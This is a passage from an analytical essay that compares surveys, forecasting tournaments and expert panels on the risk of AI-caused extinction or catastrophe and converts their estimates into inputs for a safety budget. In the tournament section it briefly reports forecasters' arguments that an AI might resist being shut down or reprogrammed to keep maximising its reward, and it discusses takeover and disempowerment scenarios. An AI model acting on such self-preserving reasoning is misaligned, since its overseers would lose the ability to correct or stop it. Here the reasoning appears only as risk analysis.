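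That second objection applies to only one of the four questions in the table, on overall impact. The three on extinction don't rest on that assumption, and their mean answers are higher. AI Impacts answers the objection about perspective by saying that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. Nobody knows how many others declined to take part for Dietterich's reasons. When AI Impacts gave people who ignored the 2024 survey a quick way to explain why, only twelve did, and two of them mentioned the harm they expected from such research.

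Survey respondents may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In an experiment by the organisers of the forecasting tournament, college graduates first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their own estimates as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its results, because someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and feels obliged to write a whole number would put 0% or 1%. This is a good argument for trained researchers, but the question format could still have raised their estimates by a smaller amount.

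### What safety researchers estimate

Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The recipients included researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, and people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, two university institutes and the funder Open Philanthropy to forward the questions to the right colleagues.

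He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. For "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. For "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

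Neither question mentions extinction or sets a deadline. One respondent pointed out that a future far better than the present might still count as a drastic loss if it could have been even better. So a calculation that values each death at $10 million can't use the 20% and 30%.

These surveys do help estimate a different input, the mitigable share of the risk. Bensinger told people to compare the actual future with one in which humanity makes an enormous research effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years. His respondents' median answers were 20% for the loss from too little research and 30% for the loss from AI that doesn't do what people intended, which suggests that such an effort might remove about two-thirds of the latter risk. Jones assumed half. The ratio is crude because the first loss isn't strictly part of the second, and some respondents gave the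 first a higher probability. One person answered 20% for the first and 90% for the second, because they thought technical research was necessary but nowhere near sufficient.

Bensinger advised caution because people's views may have affected whether they replied, and some may have known that he considered the risk high. Even so, the results were lower than he had expected. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim similar to the one about too little research. Of the 19 respondents who named one of those organisations and described themselves as technical or strategy researchers, 11 did.

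The February 2026 poll of safety leaders used wording closer to that of AI Impacts. It asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", from any cause. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave at least 70%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the machine-learning researchers' median.

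Much of that 25% may refer to outcomes other than extinction. One leader put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which the leader thought might not make the future bad. Others used "disempowerment" only for futures in which human values are lost as well as human control. Counting the whole 25% as deaths when setting a budget would overstate the risk of death that several of these people believe in.

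### Does studying the risk raise the estimate?

The leaders answered before a meeting on threats to humanity's survival. Critics objected that the organisers had chosen the guests partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and one organiser accepted this as fair for an event with that purpose. Selection can be even stronger when people decide for themselves whether to attend. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to an event at Harvard answered a version of the general AI Impacts question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, though the wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed since the AI Impacts survey.

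AI Impacts' data show how much selection alone could raise the median forecast among safety researchers, even if none of them had learned anything that changed their own. Of the 1,321 people who answered the general question, 47% gave at least 10%. If only those people would ever consider a career in AI safety, their median would lie at about the 76th percentile of all the answers. Grace and colleagues report a distance of 19 points between the 25th and the 75th percentile. The 25th lies between zero and the median of 5%, so the 75th lies between 19% and 24%. A safety field recruited this way would have a median of roughly 20%, not far from the leaders' 25%.

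Safety researchers can offer another explanation, that people become more worried as they learn the arguments. The survey of machine-learning researchers gives this some support. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among those who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject, and 5% among those who had thought about it little. But people may also think more about the subject because they are already worried, and 9% is still much nearer to 5% than to 25%.

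Familiarity with the arguments varies a good deal. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet many did not know specific concepts from safety research. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent, and the camps disagreed about how important safety work is. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it can't show whether people joined their camp before or after they encountered the arguments.

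Selection doesn't make the safety researchers wrong, and it may affect machine-learning researchers too. Anyone who expected AI to kill everyone would have a strong reason not to build it, and people who earn their living from AI have a reason to think it safe. If money had a large effect on forecasts, researchers in industry should be less worried than those in universities, but Grace and colleagues found a median forecast of 5% in both groups.

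## Superforecasters and experts in forecasting tournaments and panels

Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey typically spent 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire. The forecasting tournament, the XPT, took much more work. From June to October 2022, participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, wrote out their reasons, and tried to persuade those who disagreed. When recruiting experts, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks.

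### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar swaps these two numbers, which must be a mistake, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The experts came from several fields, and only 32 of them specialised in AI. The experts' median of 3% for extinction from AI is based on 29 answers.

The median of 29 forecasts can change considerably when a few people drop out. After the tournament, 23 AI experts answered a follow-up survey from the organisers, and 21 of them had forecast extinction from AI by 2100 in the tournament. The median tournament forecast of those 21 was 2%, compared with 3% for all 29.

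The organisers recruited experts by writing to university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts then screened several hundred applicants by their publications and work history. About 42% of the experts they chose had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. These figures cover experts in all fields, but they suggest that the 3% comes from a group that was inclined to worry before the tournament began.

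Participants forecast in four stages, first alone and then in teams. Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments for higher and lower numbers. The call for experts offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and the best rationales won prizes. Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded long-range forecasts partly by how well people predicted other participants' answers.

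The tournament involved less debate than its four-month length suggests. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that attempts at persuasion were spread over 59 questions and had achieved most of what they were going to achieve after a couple of weeks. According to a reader of the tournament's report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Other participants recalled teammates who posted hasty notes or none at all. The two sides' failure to converge is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they could never converge.

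### The forecasts for AI

The tournament asked for each probability at three dates. All the figures are medians.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
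| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Superforecasters and experts disagree more about extinction risk at earlier dates. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 8 for 2100, 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. Superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of their extinction risk after 2050, while experts placed a little under two-thirds of theirs there. This matters for anyone who plans spending a decade at a time, as Jones does, because the two groups disagree most about the years the money would cover.

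Part of the gap may reflect general pessimism rather than views about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert across all fields gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. People who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pandemics and nuclear weapons. But experts and superforecasters were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, so general pessimism can't explain all of the disagreement.

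The background material may have influenced the answers too. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and a reader of Hadshar's account pointed out that four of them were exactly 5%. If participants relied on that list, the experts' 3% isn't fully independent of earlier surveys. The superforecasters saw the same list and still estimated 0.38%, so either they gave it little weight or they would have gone lower without it.

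### The case for low numbers and the case for high ones

Teams wrote the rationales jointly and only sometimes recorded who made each argument for or against a high forecast. One dispute was about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Forecasters with low forecasts argued that current methods would need at least one more breakthrough and that people in the field had long promised too much. Those with higher forecasts pointed to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to. One forecaster named four newer systems and thought that most researchers ten years earlier would have called any of them very unlikely by 2022.

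McCluskey found that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

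The other main dispute was about how AI could kill almost everyone. By the tournament's definition, humanity avoids extinction if 5,000 people survive. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that perhaps ten thousand belong to peoples who have no contact with the outside world and don't depend on it. The team argued that an AI trying to stop humans from switching it off would have no reason to hunt these people down.

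Forecasters on the other side replied that an AI could cause extinction without hunting people down. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to keep metal from corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers, and either would kill people everywhere as a side effect. These forecasters also expected an AI that does its own research to invent technologies that nobody in the tournament could name.

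The point about remote survivors is sound and helps explain why superforecasters thought extinction less than a fifth as likely as a catastrophe. But an event can kill 800 million people without reaching places as remote as the Sahara, so the point doesn't explain why their figure for a catastrophe is less than a fifth of the experts'. That gap must come from other disagreements, such as how fast AI will progress, or whether AI systems will gain enough power to do such damage and have any reason to do it.

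The forecasters who gave low estimates of the risk expected humans to stay in charge of anything dangerous. One saw no reason to give an AI control of nuclear weapons, since nuclear decisions don't need its speed and its errors would be disastrous. Another team thought armed forces probably would give an AI that control, because they already want to respond faster to a suspected attack. Some participants also doubted that an AI would bear humans any ill will. Others thought an AI could be dangerous without it, because a system built to maximise some reward would get more of it if nobody could shut the system down or reprogram it.

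One argument for a high probability of catastrophe, which several forecasters accepted, is that a single careless developer would be enough to cause one. If so, research that makes careful companies' systems safer leaves much of the danger in place. Anyone persuaded by this argument should raise their estimate of the risk but lower their estimate of the share that research alone can remove. They might reasonably put more of the budget into enforcement.

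### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

The follow-up survey tested how much the forecasts depend on when advanced AI arrives. One version asked participants to assume that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) exists by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy as deeply as such systems would. A second version assumed *transformative AI*, defined by a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any previous year. The first row of the table gives the respondents' earlier tournament forecasts, which they made without either assumption.

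| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% |

Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecast of extinction from AI once they assume advanced AI by 2070, but some of this apparent rise could come from a change in the question. The tournament asked for the probability that AI causes extinction, while the follow-up, as Hadshar quotes it, asked only for "the probability of human extinction". Someone who took this literally would have included nuclear war and every other cause. The tournament medians for extinction by 2100 from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds, the same figures that the two groups gave in the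 follow-up after assuming AGI. The match may be a coincidence, since the follow-up had fewer respondents and its expert figures come from AI specialists only.

Suppose all of the rise is real. Timing would still explain little of the disagreement. In the same follow-up, superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75% and experts put it at 16%, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The superforecasters' overall risk should equal the risk with transformative AI and the risk without it, each weighted by its probability:

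3.75% × 1% + 96.25% × r = 0.225%

Here r is the risk of extinction from AI if transformative AI has not arrived by 2070, for instance because it arrives later. It comes to about 0.195%. If the superforecasters now accepted the experts' 16% and changed nothing else, their overall risk would be

16% × 1% + 84% × 0.195% ≈ 0.32%

That is about a sixth of the experts' 2%. The result is approximate because medians don't combine exactly this way, but no choice of date would make the two estimates equal. Even if the superforecasters were certain of transformative AI by 2070, their estimate would be 1%, half of what the experts gave without that certainty. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what advanced AI would do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a wider gap in a later project that brought concerned experts and sceptical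 forecasters together. The experts put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the forecasters put it at 0.12%.

The superforecasters' 3.75% is also hard to reconcile with their other forecasts. The research group Epoch AI has a model that uses inputs such as future spending on AI training to predict when transformative AI will arrive. With inputs taken from the superforecasters' own tournament forecasts, the model gives a 53% chance that it arrives by 2070. The superforecasters may have had good reasons to distrust the model, and using 53% in the calculation above raises their estimate of extinction risk only to about 0.6%.

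### Where each group would put the money

Before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants three questions about how they would divide resources among different risks. The resources were an additional $10,000 for avoiding existential risk, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody yet spends anything on avoiding catastrophes.

AI received the largest share in every case except the superforecasters' allocation of the $50 billion after the tournament, when they gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Both groups gave AI a smaller share of the $50 billion than of the $10,000 or the researchers' time.

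Hadshar suggests that superforecasters considered AI underfunded at the time, so the next dollar would do the most good there even if nuclear risk deserved more money overall. The wording may also matter, because the $10,000 question mentions existential risk and the $50 billion question mentions catastrophic risk. Superforecasters thought extinction by 2100 was about five times as likely from AI as from nuclear war (0.38% against 0.074%), but they thought a nuclear catastrophe by then was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%). Someone who followed their own forecasts could therefore put AI first on the $10,000 question and nuclear weapons first on the $50 billion question. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because before the tournament superforecasters had put AI first on the $50 billion question too.

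These answers are much more useful to a foundation that has already set aside a fixed sum for existential risk than to a finance ministry that has to decide how large the sum should be. The foundation can give AI the largest share without deciding who is right about the probability, since both groups would do so. But participants had to spend all of the $10,000 on one risk or another, so a superforecaster could think AI safety the best use of that money and also think that, at a risk of 0.38%, a large national programme would cost more than it is worth.

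### The panel of 2026

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to its members every month. The panel is much larger and more varied than the XPT's group of AI experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 58 superforecasters and 277 experts, made up of 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Any difference between the expert forecasts of 2022 and those of 2026 may be due as much to the change in who was asked as to what experts have learned.

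Respondents in the May and June 2026 wave estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity, if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. The table's last column gives the XPT experts' forecasts, which assumed no particular pace of AI progress.

| AI catastrophe by | LEAP experts, slow progress | LEAP experts, rapid progress | XPT AI experts, 2022 |
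|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 12% |

For 2050 and 2100, the newer panel's forecasts are close to those of the XPT experts only when it assumes rapid progress. If it assumes slow progress, its median for 2100 is almost the same as the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%. Switching between the two scenarios therefore changes the panel's median about as much as switching between experts and superforecasters did in 2022.

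Which column a budget should use depends on how likely rapid progress is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the great majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies predicted when they spoke of imminent superintelligence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before that survey closed in May, an Anthropic model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Such quick progress makes a budget based on the slow column alone harder to defend, though this is a narrow measure and doesn't put the world in the rapid scenario, which also requires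 AI to match the best humans at physical tasks by 2030.

The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid AI progress, their median estimate for 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%, which leaves about 5% for other causes, the same as in the rapid scenario. So the experts thought faster AI progress would raise the risk from AI without much changing the risk from other causes. Some of them rejected this division because they thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

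Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

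The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only the experts' median forecasts for an AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the gap with superforecasters has narrowed since 2022. On less extreme questions, the gap has nearly disappeared. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, slightly more than the experts' 62%.

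The two groups' forecasts of timing have also converged. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Respondents also rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them.

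Superforecasters can hardly be giving low numbers now because they expect AI to stay weak or harmless. But the 2022 answers suggest that agreeing with experts about timing would bring their extinction forecasts only part of the way to the experts' forecasts. A forecaster who expects an event that kills 50 people may also still think one that kills 800 million is unlikely.

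## Putting the estimates on one scale

Jones's formula requires the chance that AI kills a person alive today during the years the budget covers, assuming nobody spends anything to prevent it. No survey or tournament asked for that number. Estimating it from the published medians means adjusting for differences in the event, the period, the assumed safety work and the date of the forecast, and each adjustment needs an assumption that a reasonable person could reject.

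### From "doom" to deaths

The machine-learning researchers' 5% and the safety leaders' 25% include disempowerment, which a formula based on deaths can't count. Splitting each figure evenly between extinction and disempowerment would leave 2.5% and 12.5% for extinction, but an even split is only a guess. One person who expects AI to take over said extinction or permanent collapse would be only about a quarter of the disasters they had in mind, because they saw no reason for the population to fall that far in a typical takeover. That share would give about 1.3% and 6.3%. Either split could still miss some deaths, since an AI could kill a great many people while taking control and leave the rest alive.

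The tournament's extinction forecasts need a correction in the other direction, because they leave out disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people and spare everyone else. *Expected mortality* includes them. It is the share of humanity that would die in each outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome. A catastrophe in the XPT kills more than 10% of people, so the lowest expected mortality consistent with the medians is

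superforecasters: 0.38% + (2.13% − 0.38%) × 10% ≈ 0.56%

AI experts: 3% + (12% − 3%) × 10% = 3.9%

If the typical catastrophe short of extinction killed 30% of people instead, the results would be 0.9% and 5.7%. Counting these smaller disasters narrows the gap between the groups from a factor of about 8 to 7 or less, because superforecasters assign a larger share of their catastrophe risk to events with many survivors.

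The 0.56% and 3.9% are approximations, because adding or subtracting medians doesn't generally give the median of the individual sums or differences. For example, three forecasters might put extinction at 0.1%, 0.4% and 1%, and a catastrophe at 5%, 0.5% and 2%, in the same order. The medians are 0.4% and 2%, which differ by 1.6 points, but the forecasters' own differences are 4.9, 0.1 and 1 point, with a median of 1. Exact figures would require the individual answers.

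### From a century to a decade

Jones's main case covers ten years, while most of the forecasts run to 2100. The simplest conversion assumes a constant hazard, meaning that every decade carries the same risk for those who reach it. If P is the probability over T years, the risk per decade is

1 − (1 − P)^(10/T)

The superforecasters' 0.38% over 78 years converts to about 0.05% a decade, and the AI experts' 3% over the same period converts to 0.39%. The machine-learning researchers' 5% becomes 0.51% if it covers a century, as it did for respondents whose question set a 100-year limit. The safety leaders' 25% covers 2026 to 2100 and becomes 3.8%.

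The deadline can matter as much as the probability. Hadshar's list of earlier estimates includes one of 5% by 2070 from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The machine-learning researchers' median is also 5%, but Carlsmith's shorter deadline makes his estimate about 1% a decade, twice theirs.

The XPT forecasters did not assume a constant hazard. They gave extinction forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, from which the rate in each period follows:

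| Period | Superforecasters, risk per decade | AI experts, risk per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.015% | 0.54% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.07% | 0.39% |

The superforecasters' rate keeps rising, while the experts' rate is highest between 2031 and 2050. If the risk is spread evenly within each period, the extinction risk over a 2027 to 2036 budget is 0.009% on the superforecasters' numbers and 0.34% on the experts'. The constant hazard is therefore roughly right for the experts but more than five times too high for the superforecasters. It also greatly understates their disagreement about extinction in that decade, which is a factor of 37. When smaller catastrophes are included, expected mortality over the ten years is 0.03% for the superforecasters and 0.46% for the experts, a factor of 15. About 70% of the superforecasters' expected deaths in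 that decade come from disasters that most of humanity survives.

A much cruder shortcut is to treat the whole forecast as the risk for the next ten years. For the superforecasters, this would mean using 0.38%, more than 40 times the risk they assigned to the decade. The shortcut distorts the safety leaders' forecast less, because their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. If half of their 25% risk fell within the next ten years, the risk for the decade would be 12.5%, more than three times the 3.8% from a constant hazard.

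There is also a reasonable argument for counting risk beyond the decade, because research paid for in 2027 may still make AI safer in 2060. Inspectors prevent accidents only while they are funded, so the ten-year figure suits inspection better than research. Even for research, removing a percentage point of risk in 2060 is worth less to people alive today than removing one now, because many of them will have died of other causes by then.

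### The safety work that forecasters take for granted

The formula starts from the risk without any safety spending, but most forecasts assume some spending. Neither the XPT nor the AI Impacts survey asked for estimates of the risk both with and without safety spending. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked for both, but for a different event.

Its 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which people answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. Each expert rated only the kinds of risk they knew about, spreading 100 points over five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, once for each of two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed that organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.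 The table gives the average probability of the worst level, "catastrophic", for five of the 24 risks.

| Kind of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
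| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The levels can't serve as estimates of extinction. An event could reach the worst level by causing a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or even a worldwide loss of privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, which published the full scale of ten types of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any one type reached, so a disaster with no deaths could count as catastrophic.

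The ratio between the estimates for the two scenarios is more useful than either estimate alone. For AI with conflicting goals, the risk closest to the one in the XPT, the business-as-usual estimate is 17%, about 1.9 times the 9% estimate with mitigations. A forecaster who assumed the mitigations would happen should multiply their estimate by 1.9 to get the baseline. One who thought the two scenarios equally likely would have given the average, 13%, and should multiply by only 1.3. Business as usual includes the safety work already under way, so it isn't quite the zero-spending baseline in Jones's formula, but it is a better starting point than zero spending for a government deciding whether to add money to what others already spend.

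This correction raises everyone's estimate, and it narrows the gap only if the low forecasters assumed more safety work than the high ones. Some low forecasters probably did, since XPT teams cited future regulation as a reason for low numbers. But even if every superforecaster had assumed full mitigation and no expert had assumed any, the superforecasters' 0.38% would rise only to about 0.7%, and the experts' 3% would still be about four times as high.

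The same ratios set a lower bound of 39% to 58% on the mitigable share, because unlimited spending can cut a risk by at least as much as pragmatic efforts can. Jones's value of 50% lies inside that range, so it looks low, if anything. The estimates differ much more on cost. On Jones's baseline curve, cutting a risk by 47% would cost about four years of the country's GDP, and no amount of spending could cut it by 58%. The Delphi experts expected cuts of this size from measures that governments and companies would find cost-effective.

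The experts may have been too hopeful, and the study gives no way to check, because the organisers did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. They kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that naming a share of GDP would anchor the answers, and they accept that different experts may have pictured different policies. Measures that prevent a $100 billion cyberattack may also do very little against an AI capable of killing everyone. The Delphi ratios are a reason to try a mitigable share above 50% in the formula, but they don't show how much risk a given sum removes.

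### From 2022 to 2026

The XPT forecasts date from 2022, but one answer from the follow-up survey can be updated. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070. Multiplying that 1% by a newer probability of AGI by 2070 gives a rough idea of what they might say now.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel supplies the weight. Its median expert, who gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, put a 25% chance on its arriving by 2039 in that case, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The chance by 2065 is then 80% × 75%, or 60%, and a few more years bring it to about 65% by 2070. The updated extinction risk is

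65% × 1% = 0.65%

Futures without AGI by 2070 would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. The 0.65% estimate is nearly three times the 0.225% the same superforecasters had given in the tournament, and 1.7 times the full group's 0.38%.

The two definitions of AGI don't match. The XPT follow-up's AGI had to replace all human labour cheaply, or change the economy as deeply. The panel's AGI must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as the human. The panel's definition requires higher quality but excludes physical work and allows a high cost, so it will probably be met first. A weight of 65% is therefore too high. With a weight of 40%, the product would be 0.4%.

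The 1% forecast covers extinction from any cause, so it is too high for AI alone. On the other hand, a person who was surprised by the idea of AGI before 2070 may have pictured it arriving in the 2060s, which leaves only three or four decades before 2100, while the 2026 superforecasters' median date of 2047 leaves more than five. The superforecasters did think longer exposure matters, since they raised their forecast from 1% to 3% when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200. Nobody has asked them the 2022 question again, so 0.65% is a fairly generous guess at their current view.

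The AI experts gave 6% on the same condition, and applying the same weight reduces this to 3.9%. Their figure is now six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times among the people who answered the follow-up. With a common weight, the two groups differ only in their estimates of what happens after AGI arrives, which are 6% and 1%.

The 2026 panel's own catastrophe forecasts can be mixed in a similar way. Its experts gave 2% by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and *Introducing LEAP* reports weights of 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one. The remaining 49% belongs to a scenario in between. If the risk there is m, the overall risk is

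28% × 2% + 49% × m + 23% × 10%

This comes to 3.8% if the middle scenario is as safe as the slow one and 7.8% if it is as dangerous as the rapid one. The weights are only a stand-in for probabilities, because the question was what share of panellists would choose each scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also reports the expert panel's forecasts without any scenario, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 5% matches the weighted average of the three scenarios if the middle one carries a risk of about 4.4%. Doubling the weight on the rapid-progress scenario to 46%, and reducing the other two weights in proportion, would raise the average only to about 6.5%. Someone who thinks the panel was too slow to notice recent progress therefore has a reason to raise its forecast, but only slightly.

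Newer estimates are not always higher than older ones. The 2026 panel's 5% is less than half of the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022, although the panel draws on a much wider range of people. On 10 September 2026 the institute also put the question to four leading AI models, whose median forecast for 2100 was 12.3%, close to the XPT experts' figure. The models' forecasts for a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

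### How much of the gap remains

The last column of the table below gives expected mortality per decade, assuming a constant hazard. The calculation counts half of the machine-learning researchers' and safety leaders' figures as deaths. For the updated XPT rows, it assumes that smaller catastrophes have become more likely in the same proportion as extinction. The 2026 panel forecast catastrophes only, so its row uses the XPT groups' view that extinction makes up 18% to 25% of catastrophe risk.

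| Source | Published or updated figure | The same figure per decade | Expected mortality per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% (extinction) | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| XPT superforecasters, updated to 2026 | 0.65% (extinction) | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 3% (extinction) | 0.39% | 0.51% |
| XPT AI experts, updated to 2026 | 3.9% (extinction) | 0.54% | 0.70% |
| 2026 panel's experts | 5% (catastrophe) | 0.69% | about 0.2% |
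| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | 5% (extinction or disempowerment) | 0.51% | 0.25% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | 25% (extinction or disempowerment, any cause) | 3.8% | 1.8% |

None of these figures includes the correction for safety work, which would multiply each of them by something between 1 and 1.9.

The safety leaders' published median is 66 times the superforecasters'. Conversion lowers the ratio to 25, and updating the superforecasters' figure as well lowers it to 14. Differences in the questions and dates thus account for a factor of nearly 5. The remaining factor of about 14 depends heavily on how much of the 25% is extinction. It would be about 7 if a quarter is extinction and about 30 if all of it is.

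Machine-learning researchers' published estimate of 5% is higher than the 3% from the XPT's AI experts, but the researchers' expected mortality is only half that of the experts, because part of the 5% covers futures in which people survive. The researchers' expected mortality is close to that of the 2026 panel.

Conversion narrows the gap much less inside the XPT, where everyone answered the same questions. The experts' figure starts at 8 times the superforecasters' and is still 5 times as high after the update. For a budget that counts only deaths in the coming decade, using the forecasters' own dates raises the factor to 15. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's later adversarial collaboration also remained far apart despite sharing a definition. The organisers had picked the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between them is weak evidence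 about experts in general, but differences in wording can't explain it.

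## The budget each source implies

Jones never ran these four forecasts through his rule one by one, so the budgets below are new calculations with his inputs and not results he published. The share of GDP to spend each year, s, solves

e^(a × s) = a × f × d × B × (1 − s)²

Here d is the baseline risk over the decade, f is the mitigable share (0.5) and a is ten times the natural logarithm of 2, or 6.93. The value of a remaining life, B, is 122 in his March 2025 draft and 12.2 with matching units.

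The first table spreads each forecast evenly over its period. It uses the medians without adjustment, so disempowerment counts as death for the last two groups. The final column gives the value of the safety that the first dollar buys, with matching units.

| Source | Risk per decade | Budget as the draft has it, % of GDP a year | Budget with matching units | Return on the first dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
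| XPT superforecasters | 0.05% | 0 | 0 | $0.02 |
| XPT AI experts | 0.39% | 5.6 | 0 | $0.16 |
| Machine-learning researchers | 0.51% | 8.6 | 0 | $0.22 |
| Safety leaders | 3.8% | 29.9 | 5.3 | $1.61 |

In the draft, switching from the superforecasters' forecast to the AI experts' raises the implied budget from zero to about $1.7 trillion a year. When the units match, both forecasts imply a budget of zero, and only the safety leaders' forecast supports any spending. That spending depends on counting disempowerment as well as extinction. If extinction makes up half of the safety leaders' 25%, the risk of death is 1.8% a decade, below the 2.4% at which the corrected budget becomes positive.

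### When the danger arrives

The second table assumes that all of the forecast risk falls within the next ten years, instead of assuming that it is spread evenly over time.

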